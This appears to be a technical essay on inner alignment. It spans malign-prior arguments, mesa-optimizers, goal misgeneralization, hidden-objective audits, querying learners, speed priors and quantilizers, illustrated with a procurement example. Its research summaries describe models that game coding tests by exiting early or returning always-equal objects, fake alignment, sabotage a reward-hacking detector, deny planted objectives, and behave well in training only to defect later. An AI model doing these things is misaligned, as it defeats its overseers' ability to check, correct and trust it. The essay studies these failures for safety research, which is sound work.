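Since the data cannot separate A from B, the choice depends on the prior. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed one that covers every program. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, describe it as feeding coin flips to a universal computer, a machine that can run any program. The prior probability of a string x is the chance that the output begins with x:

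M(x) = sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. To predict the next symbol after x, one divides the probability of x followed by that symbol by the probability of x. This amounts to a vote among all the programs that fit the data so far, in which each program's vote halves with every extra bit of length.

Suppose program A is 500 bits long and program B is 490. B then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of A. If no other program fits the records, B gets 99.9 per cent of the vote on the first large job. Ten bits is little more than one character of ordinary text. B could be shorter if A needs code to extend its estimates to large jobs and B instead defaults to the first firm in its table.

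Results from large jobs can overcome this lead. If A gives each actual result a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.1, each result multiplies the odds in favour of A by nine, and A overtakes B after four results. If B gave a result zero probability, that result eliminates B immediately.

Program length also depends on the programming language. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu imagines a version of Python in which a letter or digit outside quotation marks counts only if the programmer types it ten times in a row. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is to put normal Python code in quotation marks and run it with `exec`. If the new language had security features that normal Python lacks, most of the shortest programs would bypass them. Switching between universal languages changes the length of any program by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number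 can easily exceed ten.

No computer can calculate Solomonoff's predictions exactly. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit that the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A program can generate this sequence, but the predictor never learns it.

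### What the error bound permits

The attraction of Solomonoff's prior is a guarantee about its total error. Let μ be the true process that generates the data and K(μ) the length of the shortest program for it. That program is part of the mixture, so M(x) is at least 2^−K(μ) times μ(x). Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ)

The left-hand side is the predictor's total log loss, the sum of −log₂ of the probability it gave to each actual outcome. This loss can exceed that of the true process by at most K(μ) bits, however long the sequence. Sterkenburg gives the general result that a mixture's loss exceeds that of any one of its members by at most −log₂ of that member's prior weight.

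If program A is the true process and its shortest form is 500 bits long, the total extra loss is at most 500 bits, no matter how many predictions there are. When the true process has no randomness, each prediction that gives the correct answer a probability of one half or less adds at least one bit of loss, so there can be at most 500 such predictions. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) add in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that, for a process without randomness, the probability of a wrong prediction at step t is below 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of steps.

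Now suppose that only A and B still fit the records, and that B is certain, and wrong, about the first large job. The mixture gives the correct outcome a probability of about 1/1,025, a loss of 10 bits. This outcome rules out B. Ruling out all the other programs had already added about 490 bits of extra loss, so the total is now 500. The guarantee still holds, although the office may have lost a $50 million project, because the bound adds up errors without weighting them by their consequences. Chernov and colleagues note that the prior covers so many possible processes that nothing useful can be said about its accuracy at a particular moment.

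They also prove a bound on future errors. After the predictor has seen a record x, its remaining extra loss is at most about K(μ | x) + K(length of x), where K(μ | x) is the number of bits needed to describe the true process μ to someone who knows x. In their example, the data is one complicated picture repeated forever. The original bound allows millions of errors, because a random picture of 512 by 512 pixels takes about 6.3 million bits to describe. After the first copy, the new bound allows only a few, because that copy reveals the whole pattern. Seeing 5,000 small jobs does not help as much, because they do not reveal the rule for large ones.

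### The argument that the prior is malign

Program B's bias could be a coding accident. In a 2016 essay, Paul Christiano argued that much of the weight in Solomonoff's prior may belong to malign hypotheses, programs in which something biases the predictions to further its own goal. His argument has four premises.

The first is that very short programs can contain reasoners. Solomonoff's prior penalizes length but not running time, so a short program may simulate a universe with simple laws for as long as it takes intelligent life to evolve and spread. Xu estimates the length with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. He counts about 4 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern and 2 for an instruction such as "report this cell every so many steps". He rounds the total to 16 bytes and considers anything from 10 to 1,000 plausible. The weakest part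 of the estimate is the assumption that some 8 by 8 starting pattern leads to intelligent life.

The second premise is that some of these reasoners would want to influence the prior. If they discover that their universe has simple laws, they can infer that it carries weight in predictions made with Solomonoff's prior. Someone elsewhere may base an important decision on such predictions, and the reasoners could affect that decision by controlling the cells that the program reports. Only a few of them need to try. A plan that a civilization adopts with probability 1 in 1,000 adds only about 10 bits to the description length.

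Third, the reasoners must be able to predict our data. They could simulate other universes, look for places where someone uses the prior to make an important decision, and output the observations made there. They would predict accurately until the decision and then give whatever false prediction suited them.

The fourth premise is that the reasoners' malign program can be shorter than an honest one. An honest program for predicting what a camera on Earth records needs the laws of physics and a way to single out that camera in a vast universe, which may take far more bits than the laws. The malign program needs the laws of the reasoners' universe and a place to read their message, but it doesn't have to specify which data is important, because the reasoners work that out themselves. They can also ignore anyone whose version of the prior gives their universe little weight. Xu guesses that this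 leaves one universe in a million to a billion, and that one decision in 1,000 is important enough to interest them. If both guesses are right, the malign program saves 30 to 40 bits.

If all four premises hold, malign programs may outweigh the honest one by a large factor on the questions that matter most. A program that predicts honestly and then switches need not be longer than one that never switches, because the switch isn't written into its code. The program specifies a universe, and the reasoners in that universe decide to switch.

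The outcome is less clear if many civilizations with different aims try to influence the same prediction. Xu considers the objection that their efforts would cancel out, and replies that one simple universe might have most of the weight. If 100 universes were equally simple, the civilizations in each could act with a 1 per cent chance and otherwise leave the prediction to the others.

### The dispute over bits

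Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, doubted that reasoners in such a program could find out how to control its output. In the formal definition, the machine writes its output on a tape that it can never read back, so the reasoners cannot observe which events in their world affect the tape, or whether a given event writes a 0 or a 1. They have to guess, however clever they are. For a machine with 80 output instructions and three options for each, there are 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty.

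Christiano replied that they could send the same message in many ways at once, for example by arranging star-sized clumps of matter or running physics experiments at unprecedented energies. Most rules for reading an output from a universe produce nonsense and would never predict our data. The rule for reading their message should instead be compared with the rule for reading one particular camera, which is also very hard to specify. He thought a signal designed to be easy to find would take far fewer bits to specify than a camera whose builders gave no thought to making it easy to find.

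Cohen then quantified each step. He compared the malign program with one that searches directly, without reasoners, for data that important decisions depend on. Both programs must then single out the same camera, so that step does not affect the comparison.

| What the program has to specify | Cohen's estimate in bits |
|---|---|
| A universe in which reasoners emerge | 18 |
| An output that has not begun before they act | 18 |
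| Good guesses about how to control it | 40 |
| A decision to imitate important data | 15 |
| A decision to give false predictions later | 5 |
| Total for the malign program | 96 |
| A direct search for important data | 30 |

On these figures the malign program is 66 bits longer and has less than a billionth of a billionth of the other program's weight. During the discussion Cohen lowered the third figure to 25, which still leaves a gap of 51 bits. But he allowed 18 to 150 bits for the guesses about the output and 18 to 100 for the direct search, so the malign program could be the shorter one.

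Christiano answered that if a short program can search many worlds for important data, an even shorter one can probably search them for deliberate, conspicuous messages. Cohen's first impression was that the two programs' lengths were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. They did not settle the matter, and a difference of 10 bits either way changes the relative weight a thousandfold. Nobody has written either program, so these estimates of length are intuitions.

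### Reasoning about something uncomputable

A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, raised a different problem. The reasoners live in a computable universe, so they cannot calculate Solomonoff's prior, which is uncomputable, or simulate anyone who uses it. At most they can simulate people who use a practical approximation. Any such approximation must limit running time, so it would give little or no weight to a program that simulates an entire universe before it makes a prediction. The reasoners could then influence the ideal prior, which nobody uses, but not the approximations that people use.

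Timing is also a problem. A simulation that shows how someone weighs the reasoners' universe against others must include a copy of that universe. The copy runs more slowly than the original, so by the time it reaches the moment when someone reads the output, that moment has long passed for the reasoners.

One reply was that the reasoners might understand a search well enough to influence it without simulating it exactly. An expert on a panel can similarly guess how a government will judge its advisers, and adjust her advice accordingly, without simulating the government. nostalgebraist accepted that such a gap between using a method and understanding it might exist, but pointed out that the argument depends on the gap and that no one making the argument had shown that the gap exists.

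Cole Wyeth was also sceptical at first. He thought that if sound reasoning implies that the predictor is probably in a simulation, users should take the conclusion seriously rather than call it an attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, he explains why he now thinks the argument may have some force. Solomonoff's method has no built-in assumption that a computer or a person is making the predictions, so the data could come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. An honest program therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data comes from a decision-maker on an inhabited planet. A program containing simulators who care only about decision-makers can leave out most of these bits, because the simulators' choice of target already supplies the information.

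Wyeth still sees many obstacles. The simulators' universe must be simple, produce life fairly early and have a lot of computing power, and its inhabitants must care about events in other universes. Their advantage should also fade. They may intervene at moments that are easy to describe, but these become rarer over time, because fewer than 2ᵏ moments have descriptions shorter than k bits. An observer who sees many such moments pass without interference gains evidence against the simulation, though this could take years. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice, and he isn't sure the question matters outside theory.

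David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the worry applies to an agent that thinks it may be living in a simulation, whether Solomonoff's prior or some other prior led it to think so.

A comment on Wyeth's post proposed a computable version that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time. The same kind of error bound holds, relative to the best program within those limits. Another commenter replied that a program with goals could also predict well enough on average to stay within the error bound, while choosing when to be wrong. The limits would usually exclude a full simulation of our universe, so the search might instead select a program that is itself an efficient learner.

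### Optimizers inside trained networks

Training a neural network is a search of this limited kind. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers what happens if training selects a network that performs its own search. For example, a network trained to solve many mazes could store a response to every position or learn a general procedure for planning routes. The procedure takes less space and works in new mazes, so training may favour it. The paper calls a network that performs its own search a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the score.

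The score constrains this objective only through the network's behaviour. If every training maze has its exit at a green door, planning to reach exits and planning to reach green doors earn the same score, so more training on these mazes cannot separate the two. As with programs A and B, which objective the network learns depends on which the search reaches more easily. However, training does not weight networks by 2^−ℓ, and nobody has an equivalent formula for how strongly it favours one objective over another.

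In the most worrying case, the network behaves well because it understands training. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions:

- The network's objective concerns what happens after later updates to its weights, not just the current task.
- It can work out that training is selecting it by a score, and roughly what that score rewards.
- It expects the threat of modification to end at some point.

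Such a network would do what the score rewards so that training does not change its objective, then pursue that objective once it no longer expects correction. Christiano's reasoners use the same strategy, but this version requires no simulated universe. The paper was theoretical, reported no experiments, and did not show that ordinary training produces such networks. The three conditions also require the network to have considerable knowledge of its own situation.

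### Goals that match the score only in training

Experiments soon confirmed the simpler part of the argument, that training can give a system a goal that matches the score only on the training data. In new situations, the system keeps its skills but uses them for the wrong purpose. Researchers call this failure "goal misgeneralization".

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In another game, agents had to collect keys to open chests. The training levels had more chests than keys, so collecting every key was always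 worthwhile. In levels with more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they could not use.

The researchers unintentionally created the preference for the right-hand wall by choosing training levels in which the coin was at that wall. When they placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, the failure became much less common. A few examples that distinguish the two goals can reduce the failure in a way that no number of ordinary levels can, provided the designers know which goals to separate.

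Anyone watching these agents could see the failure as soon as the coin moved, and the agents did nothing to conceal it. A bias is harder to find when nobody knows what to vary and the system's output denies it.

### A planted objective and its auditors

Anthropic tested whether investigators could find such a bias. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever it predicted reward models would rate highly, even when users would dislike the result.

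Researchers first trained the model on invented documents that described 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as a fondness for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these quirks, and finally to deny its objective when asked. The model also exploited quirks that it had seen only in the documents. So it had learned something more general than a list of habits, and this generality makes an objective dangerous on questions that nobody has scored.

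Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model for up to three days. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all identified the objective. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, studied the model's behaviour and used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret.

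The result is encouraging for developers, who have full access to their models, but less so for outsiders. It also depended on how the bias was introduced. The training data contained documents that described the quirks, so a text search could lead an investigator towards the answer, whereas a bias that arises by itself does not come with such documents.

Automated investigators have done less well on the same model. Anthropic reported in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) that an AI agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of its investigations. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42 per cent.

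*AuditBench* (2026) extended the test to 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it did not admit when asked. The behaviours included secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. An automated investigator was more successful with models that learned their behaviour from documents than with those that learned it from demonstrations. Training the models further not to confess made the audits harder. An auditor's success on one planted bias is therefore a poor predictor of its success on another. None of these experiments measures how often hidden objectives arise in ordinary training.

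### Misalignment that grew out of reward hacking

Another Anthropic study found a broad bias that nobody had trained for. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained language model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in extra training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that Anthropic had used for its own models, choosing tasks whose scorers they knew could be cheated.

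The model learned to cheat, for example by making the test program exit early with a success code, or by returning an object that compared as equal to any value, as OpenAI's o3 had done. At about the same point in training, its behaviour also got worse on tests unrelated to passing code checks. The researchers asked about its goals, and in about half of its answers it reasoned privately about how to appear aligned while having other goals. When they asked it to help build a detector for reward hacking, it tried to weaken the detector in 12 per cent of runs.

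The cheating was partly planned, because the researchers told the model about the exploits and chose vulnerable tasks. But they did not reward sabotage or deception about goals, which arose as a side effect, unlike the objective that Marks and colleagues planted. The experiment shows that exploiting one narrow score can bias a model on questions the score did not measure. It does not show how often this happens when a model must discover the exploits without help.

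Standard safety training hid part of the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained the model further on people's preferences among answers to ordinary chat requests. It then behaved well in tests that resembled chats, but the misalignment largely persisted in tasks where it acted as an agent, which the new score did not cover.

Changing the model's instructions during training had a larger effect. In some runs, the researchers added a line saying that exploiting the scorer was acceptable for this task. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but the broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The rewarded actions were the same with and without the line, so they cannot explain the difference. Plausibly, the same cheating fits two hypotheses about how to behave, "break the rules when it pays" and "do what these instructions allow", and the extra line made the second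 easier for training to reach.

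## Detecting and limiting biased hypotheses

A program's bias sometimes shows up in results that the learner already receives. If an office's forecasts understate Alder's chance of delay by ten percentage points on jobs of every size, the records of finished jobs will show it. The learner can then correct the forecasts without knowing where the bias came from.

### Experts that correct predictions

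*Online Learning 1*, an online post, describes a method of this kind devised by the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor. Each expert in her method is a rule for correcting a prediction, such as "add 0.1 whenever the bidder is Alder", whereas most learners that combine experts collect one prediction from each. The learner gives each expert a weight and outputs a fixed point, which is the prediction that the weighted combination of experts would leave unchanged.

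Suppose the learner has to state the chance p that a job will finish late. One expert always returns 0.7, and the other returns 0.5p + 0.2. With equal weights, the fixed point satisfies

p = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × (0.5p + 0.2) = 0.45 + 0.25p

so p = 0.6. The first expert would raise this to 0.7, the second would lower it to 0.5, and the two corrections cancel. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the equation becomes p = 0.3 + 0.4p and the prediction falls to 0.5.

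After each result, the learner shifts weight towards the experts that would have moved its prediction in the right direction. If half of all jobs finish late, a prediction of 0.6 is too high on average, so the second expert gains weight until the prediction settles near 0.5.

The guarantee concerns regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the loss it would have had if it had followed one expert's corrections every time. For n experts and T predictions,

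regret relative to any expert ≤ c L √(T ln n)

where c is a small constant and L limits how fast the loss can change as the weights change. The loss must be convex, as squared error is.

The proof reuses a standard result about learning weights. Let f(v) be the loss from announcing the average of the experts' corrections, weighted by v. The learner announces this average using its current weights, so f at those weights is the learner's actual loss. If v puts all the weight on one expert, f(v) is the loss from following that expert. Standard methods for learning weights guarantee that the learner's total loss is not much higher than the total of f(v) for any fixed v.

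Regret per prediction shrinks as 1/√T, so no expert on the list can keep improving the predictions by a fixed amount. But this guarantee can take a long time to become useful. For example, always understating the chance of delay by 0.1 adds 0.01 to a learner's average squared error. With 1,000 experts, a standard form of the bound rules this out only after about 140,000 predictions, although the learner may correct the error much sooner.

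### Finding the fixed point

Blum and Mansour (2007), in *From External to Internal Regret*, had already used a fixed point to choose among N actions. External regret compares a learner with the best single action, while internal regret compares it with a modified version of its own choices, as in "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft instead".

The learner runs a separate algorithm for each action i, which proposes how to redistribute the choices that would otherwise go to i. These proposals form the rows of a matrix Q, and the learner chooses actions with probabilities p such that p = pQ. With two actions and rows of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7), the solution is p = (0.75, 0.25). Solving for p is quick because the equations are linear. Over T rounds with N actions, the learner's regret relative to any rule for swapping actions grows at most in proportion to √(TN ln N).

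Blum and Mansour also allow corrections that apply only at certain times, such as when Alder bids. With K correction rules and M selections of times, the bound on regret grows in proportion to √(TN ln(MK)), so doubling the number of suspected biases raises it only slightly.

Taylor's experts can be any continuous functions. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point if the possible predictions form a closed, bounded and convex set. However, finding even an approximate one is PPAD-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. A comment on *Online Learning 1* suggested choosing the prediction at random, from a distribution that makes the experts' average correction close to zero.

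*Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) develops this idea and calls such a distribution an expected fixed point. To find one, the learner starts with any prediction, applies the combined correction m times, and picks at random from the m predictions it corrected. Their average correction is the last result minus the starting prediction, divided by m, because the intermediate predictions cancel. If the correction turns p into 1 − p and the learner starts at 0.9, the predictions alternate between 0.9 and 0.1. Their average correction is zero when m is even, even though the only true fixed point is 0.5.

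*Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that needs far fewer steps when the average correction must be extremely small. If k numbers describe the family of possible corrections, the number of rounds the learner needs is at most polynomial in k. The paper also proves that some families require at least about √k/4 rounds when the permitted regret is small. Feedback can therefore correct many suspected biases, but not every conceivable one. These results apply to losses that are linear in the learner's choice, as in many games, and do not directly cover squared error.

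None of these methods would correct program B, which matches the office's records on small jobs and favours Alder on large ones. If no large job has finished, there are no results to check an expert that corrects only the forecasts for large jobs. The forecast for the first large job then depends on weights that haven't been tested on large jobs.

The problem is easier to fix if the learner's own choices cause the lack of feedback. Blum and Mansour cover the case where a learner sees only the loss from the action it took. Such a learner has to try every action from time to time, and its regret bound is higher, growing in proportion to N√(NT ln N). For the office, this would mean sometimes giving a large job to a firm other than Alder.

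### Asking when hypotheses disagree

A learner can recognize an untested question if hypotheses with equally good records predict different answers to it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a learner that asks for help when its hypotheses disagree in this way. It imitates a human demonstrator, whose choices may be partly random, in an environment that never restarts, so a single mistake may have permanent effects.

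The learner begins with a list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator makes a choice. At each step:

1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept model assigns, and takes the action with that probability.
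3. With the remaining probability, it lets the demonstrator choose.

Suppose the purchasing office wants to imitate its head buyer, who is choosing between Alder and a rival called Birch. Four models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.0999 and 0.0001, and α is 0.01. The learner drops the last model because its weight is below 0.01 × 1. The other three give Alder probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, so they give Birch 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The learner chooses Alder with probability 0.5 and Birch with probability 0.2, and asks the buyer the remaining 30 per cent of the time.

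Suppose only two models remain, an honest one and a biased one, which agree about every small job. The biased model has 1,024 times the weight, so the learner keeps both only if α is no more than 1/1,025. On large jobs, the honest model correctly predicts that the buyer picks each firm half the time, while the biased model predicts that she always picks Alder. The learner chooses Alder half the time and asks the buyer the other half, so Alder wins 75 per cent of the time instead of 50. The learner discards the biased model the first time the buyer answers "Birch", which takes four large jobs on average.

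In general, if the learner keeps the true model, its own chance of taking an action is never higher than the demonstrator's. Asking the demonstrator can add at most that chance again, so at any one step no action is more than twice as likely as it would be under the demonstrator. But small increases can multiply over a long run, so a useful guarantee also needs a limit on how often the models disagree.

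### What the theorems guarantee

Let w be the prior weight of the true model, A the number of possible actions, and θ the probability that the learner asks at a given step. Cohen and colleagues prove that

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ A (24/w + 12) / α³

The learner may keep asking questions forever, but it must ask them less and less often. For example, asking with probability 1/√t at step t would satisfy a bound of this kind and lead to about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

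They also prove that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the learner never drops the true model, and that if it never does, its choices converge to the demonstrator's. A stronger result holds when the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way no matter who took it. The KL divergence between the course of events under the imitator and under the demonstrator then grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the average divergence per step goes to zero.

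In that setting, events that are extremely unlikely under the demonstrator also stay unlikely under the imitator. If an event has a tiny probability P under the demonstrator, the bound on its probability under the imitator shrinks roughly as 1/(ln 1/P)³, so squaring P reduces the bound only about eightfold.

The bounds are much too loose to predict how often a real learner would ask. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who chose restaurants for three clients, with 531,441 possible models of the agent's choices. A client would quit if there was strong evidence that the choices no longer matched their tastes. Over 32,768 steps, the learner asked an average of 487 times, or for about 4 per cent of the clients' requests. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. If all the models started with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum of θ³ would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

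The results also assume that the true model is on the list, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. In addition, α must be well below w, and they have no general method for estimating w.

### Objections to the querying method

Cohen presented the result in an online post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Inner alignment means ensuring that a trained program pursues the objective it was trained for. Several AI safety researchers raised objections in the comments.

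Paul Christiano was concerned that the learner would ask too many questions. Suppose only one of N models is honest, and at each of N decisions a different model disagrees with all the others. The honest model is the dissenter at one of those decisions, but the learner cannot tell which, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions may therefore grow in proportion to 1/w, and Christiano thought that w was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴). Cohen replied that most wrong models would fail early, many at a time. The number of later questions would then depend on the weight of malign models relative to honest ones.

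Vanessa Kosoy sketched a method that uses this ratio. Suppose every question has a yes-or-no answer and every model is deterministic. Let the honest model have a prior weight of at least δ, and let all the malign models together have at most ε. The learner discards models with a prior weight below δ. It answers a question if one side outweighs the other by more than ε or has no opposition, and asks otherwise. While the total weight of the remaining models is well above ε, each answer removes about half of it. After that, each answer removes at least one model. The total number of questions is roughly

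log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ

With δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.02, that is about 26. Christiano agreed that this settled the question for deterministic demonstrators but thought the ratio ε/δ could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. If a malign program is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, there are about 2¹⁰⁰ ways to pad it without making it longer than the honest one. Cohen's best guess was that the honest program would be shorter, because a malign program needs a subroutine that works out the truth. Christiano answered that a short program can generate and run a longer one, so a subroutine need not be simpler than the program that contains it.

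Koen Holtman constructed a case in which the learner asks only when it is too late. It has 10¹⁰ models with equal weight, and all except the honest one would kill the demonstrator at the same moment. If α is 10⁻⁴, the learner keeps only 10,000 models, and the honest one has a 1 in a million chance of being among them. The kept models will almost certainly all agree, so the learner kills the demonstrator without asking. When it asks later, it gets no answer, and it eventually concludes that the demonstrator always intended to do nothing from then on. This does not contradict the theorems, because 1 − α/w is negative here. An α below 10⁻¹⁰ would keep the honest model and prevent the killing.

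Evan Hubinger first wrote that Cohen had "assumed the entire inner alignment problem away". He withdrew this criticism when he realized that the Bayesian updating represented the training process, not the trained model. He still doubted that the method would work for neural networks, because training returns a single network that was easy to find, without tracking other plausible networks.

Developers could train many networks from different starting points, but the networks might all make the same mistakes. If each run independently had a 10 per cent chance of producing an honest network, 44 runs would have a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one. If all the runs always turned out alike, the chance would still be 10 per cent. Cohen agreed that an ensemble of networks might have correlated errors, and said he claimed a solution only for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

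In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Abram Demski (2021) thinks the most serious problem is that a malign model can control when the learner asks for advice. For example, by disagreeing at the right moment, it could make a self-driving car stop to ask during an emergency manoeuvre. Developers cannot avoid this by keeping the system in a safe place until it stops asking. If the models can be any programs up to a given length, one may first disagree after an extremely long time, and no computable formula limits how long.

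Asking also requires someone who can answer. The head buyer can always say which firm she would choose, though if she favours Alder, the imitator will learn to do the same. But until a large job is over, nobody knows whether Alder will finish it on time. The learner can decline to predict, which at least warns the office that its records are not enough to answer the question, but the office gets no warning if all the kept models share the same bias.

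### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a predictor that weighs many explanations of its data. It is meant to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions. Both track their uncertainty so that the system does not give overconfident answers. Bengio and colleagues suggest that it could assist researchers and also block dangerous actions by other AI systems.

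A system like this can still inherit a bias from its prior, because a weighted average of predictions stays close to program B's prediction, not program A's. A more cautious guardrail could block an action if any theory with at least one ten-thousandth of the total weight predicts serious harm. Program A has about a thousandth of the weight, so a prediction of serious harm from A would be enough to block the action, but this guardrail would also block more harmless actions. Cohen and colleagues use a similar rule, which takes the lowest probability that any kept model gives.

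In practice, a neural network would have to approximate these calculations, and its training would be another program search. The network could then give biased answers even if the exact calculations would not.

### Penalizing running time

When no feedback is available, the remaining option is to change the prior. The short programs in the malign-prior argument run long enough to simulate whole universes, so a natural remedy is to make slow programs less likely. Levin complexity, a standard measure, adds the two costs:

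length in bits + log₂(running time)

Doubling the running time adds one bit to a program's penalty. This is mild, since a simulation of 10⁶⁰ steps receives only 199 bits more than a program that stops after one step.

Demski considers a version with an adjustable time penalty. Suppose the second term is multiplied by c, and a program needs a particular string of n bits. Storing the string adds about n bits of length, while computing it in T steps adds a time penalty of c × log₂ T, ignoring the code for the computation. Computing the string therefore adds less than storing it if T is below 2^(n/c). For a string of 100 bits, this limit is about 10³⁰ steps when c = 1, but only about a million when c = 5.

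Even a strong penalty on running time may not exclude dangerous programs. A human brain has about the same processing power available for every word or decision, so a program with human-like abilities may need time only in proportion to its output. If a harmful plan requires a long calculation, the program can spread the work over years of use. Demski also notes an argument that time limits could make the problem worse, because they favour programs that allocate their computing time to pursue a goal over direct simulations of physics.

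A speed penalty does not limit a bias that is quick to compute. Program B favours the first firm in its table on large jobs, which takes no longer than estimating each firm's chance of delay. The penalty could even increase B's lead over A. The office would not find out about the bias, because there are no results from large jobs.

In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy suggested changing a different part of the prior. Her version first draws a program for the laws of the universe, with shorter programs more likely. It then draws a large machine with random connections, which extracts the observations from that universe. The prior would no longer penalize an honest hypothesis for the complicated rule that singles out a particular camera, so malign hypotheses would lose their main advantage. Christiano worried that an attacker could exploit any other flaw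 that remained in the prior. Kosoy thought that most flaws would not be exploitable.

### Can the smallest circuit be deceptive?

A stricter approach is to choose the smallest circuit that performs a task. A circuit here is a network of logic gates without loops, so its size limits how much it can compute. In the 2018 online post *Open question*, Christiano asked whether such a circuit could contain a malign reasoner, which he called a "daemon".

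There is some reason to hope that the smallest circuit for a task could not contain a daemon. The gates a daemon uses to decide whether to behave well do not improve the circuit's performance, so a smaller circuit might do the same task without them. A proof along these lines would ideally show how to remove the daemon. But *Open question* points out that if the daemon's workings are scrambled, no efficient procedure can turn the circuit into a smaller one that still does the task.

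Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that the smallest circuit may be unsafe. His argument has four steps:

1. Take a large set of tasks, each with its own training data, such as learning to classify images from labelled examples.
2. Assume that the smallest circuit for the whole set contains a general learning procedure, which finds a program for each task and then runs it.
3. Assume that on at least one task, this procedure finds a deceptive program.
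4. Combine the set into a single task that begins by drawing one of the original tasks at random, and require the same average performance. The same circuit is still the smallest, and on some inputs it runs the deceptive program.

The circuit may have no wasted gates. The circuit is small because its learning procedure is small, but that procedure may select programs for some other quality, such as a short description. Hubinger leaves open whether developers could reward a circuit for using a safe learning procedure.

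The weakest assumption is that the smallest circuit learns at all. One commenter objected that it could store the solutions instead. Hubinger replied that storage grows with the number of tasks, while the size of the learning procedure stays the same. If each stored solution took 10,000 gates and the learning procedure took 10 million, learning would need fewer gates for any set of more than 1,000 tasks. The commenter accepted that a plain table would eventually become too large, but still expected a combination of good shortcuts to beat general learning.

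Another commenter noticed that the proof never uses the assumption about learning and would work for any property, not just deception. The proof shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, there is also a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general and said the story about learning was there to make it plausible that such a set of tasks exists.

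Kosoy proposed a different counterexample, in which the task is to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. The smallest circuit for this task may need to contain a model of the opponent, and therefore a hostile planner. If the opponent knows that later games will differ from the training games, it can play the training games so that the circuit's later predictions serve the opponent's interests.

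Even a proof that the smallest circuits are safe would not apply directly to neural networks. A standard network of fixed size performs the same number of operations on every pass, whatever it computes, so ordinary training does not penalize it for using some of those operations to check whether it is still in training.

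## Selecting less strongly and keeping checks independent

Output checks, failure predictors and speed penalties each address one kind of fault. Developers can also select less strongly, which can limit gaming, rare failures and biased hypotheses all at once, even if no one has recognized the fault. They can then test the selected program with a check that wasn't used to select it.

### Quantilizers

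In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed a selector called a quantilizer. It ranks candidates by score, then picks one at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution instead of taking the highest-scoring one.

Let D(p) be the probability of program p under the base distribution. A quantilizer gives p the probability D(p)/q if p is in the top fraction, and zero otherwise. (A program on the boundary gets something in between.) So for every program,

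Q(p) ≤ D(p)/q

Now let h(p) be any harm that the score leaves out, with h(p) never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(p) and adding up over all programs gives

expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under D

*New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, says that the expected harm from a 10 per cent quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and from a 1 per cent quantilizer at most 100 times. The proof makes no assumption about the kind of harm, and nobody has to measure it.

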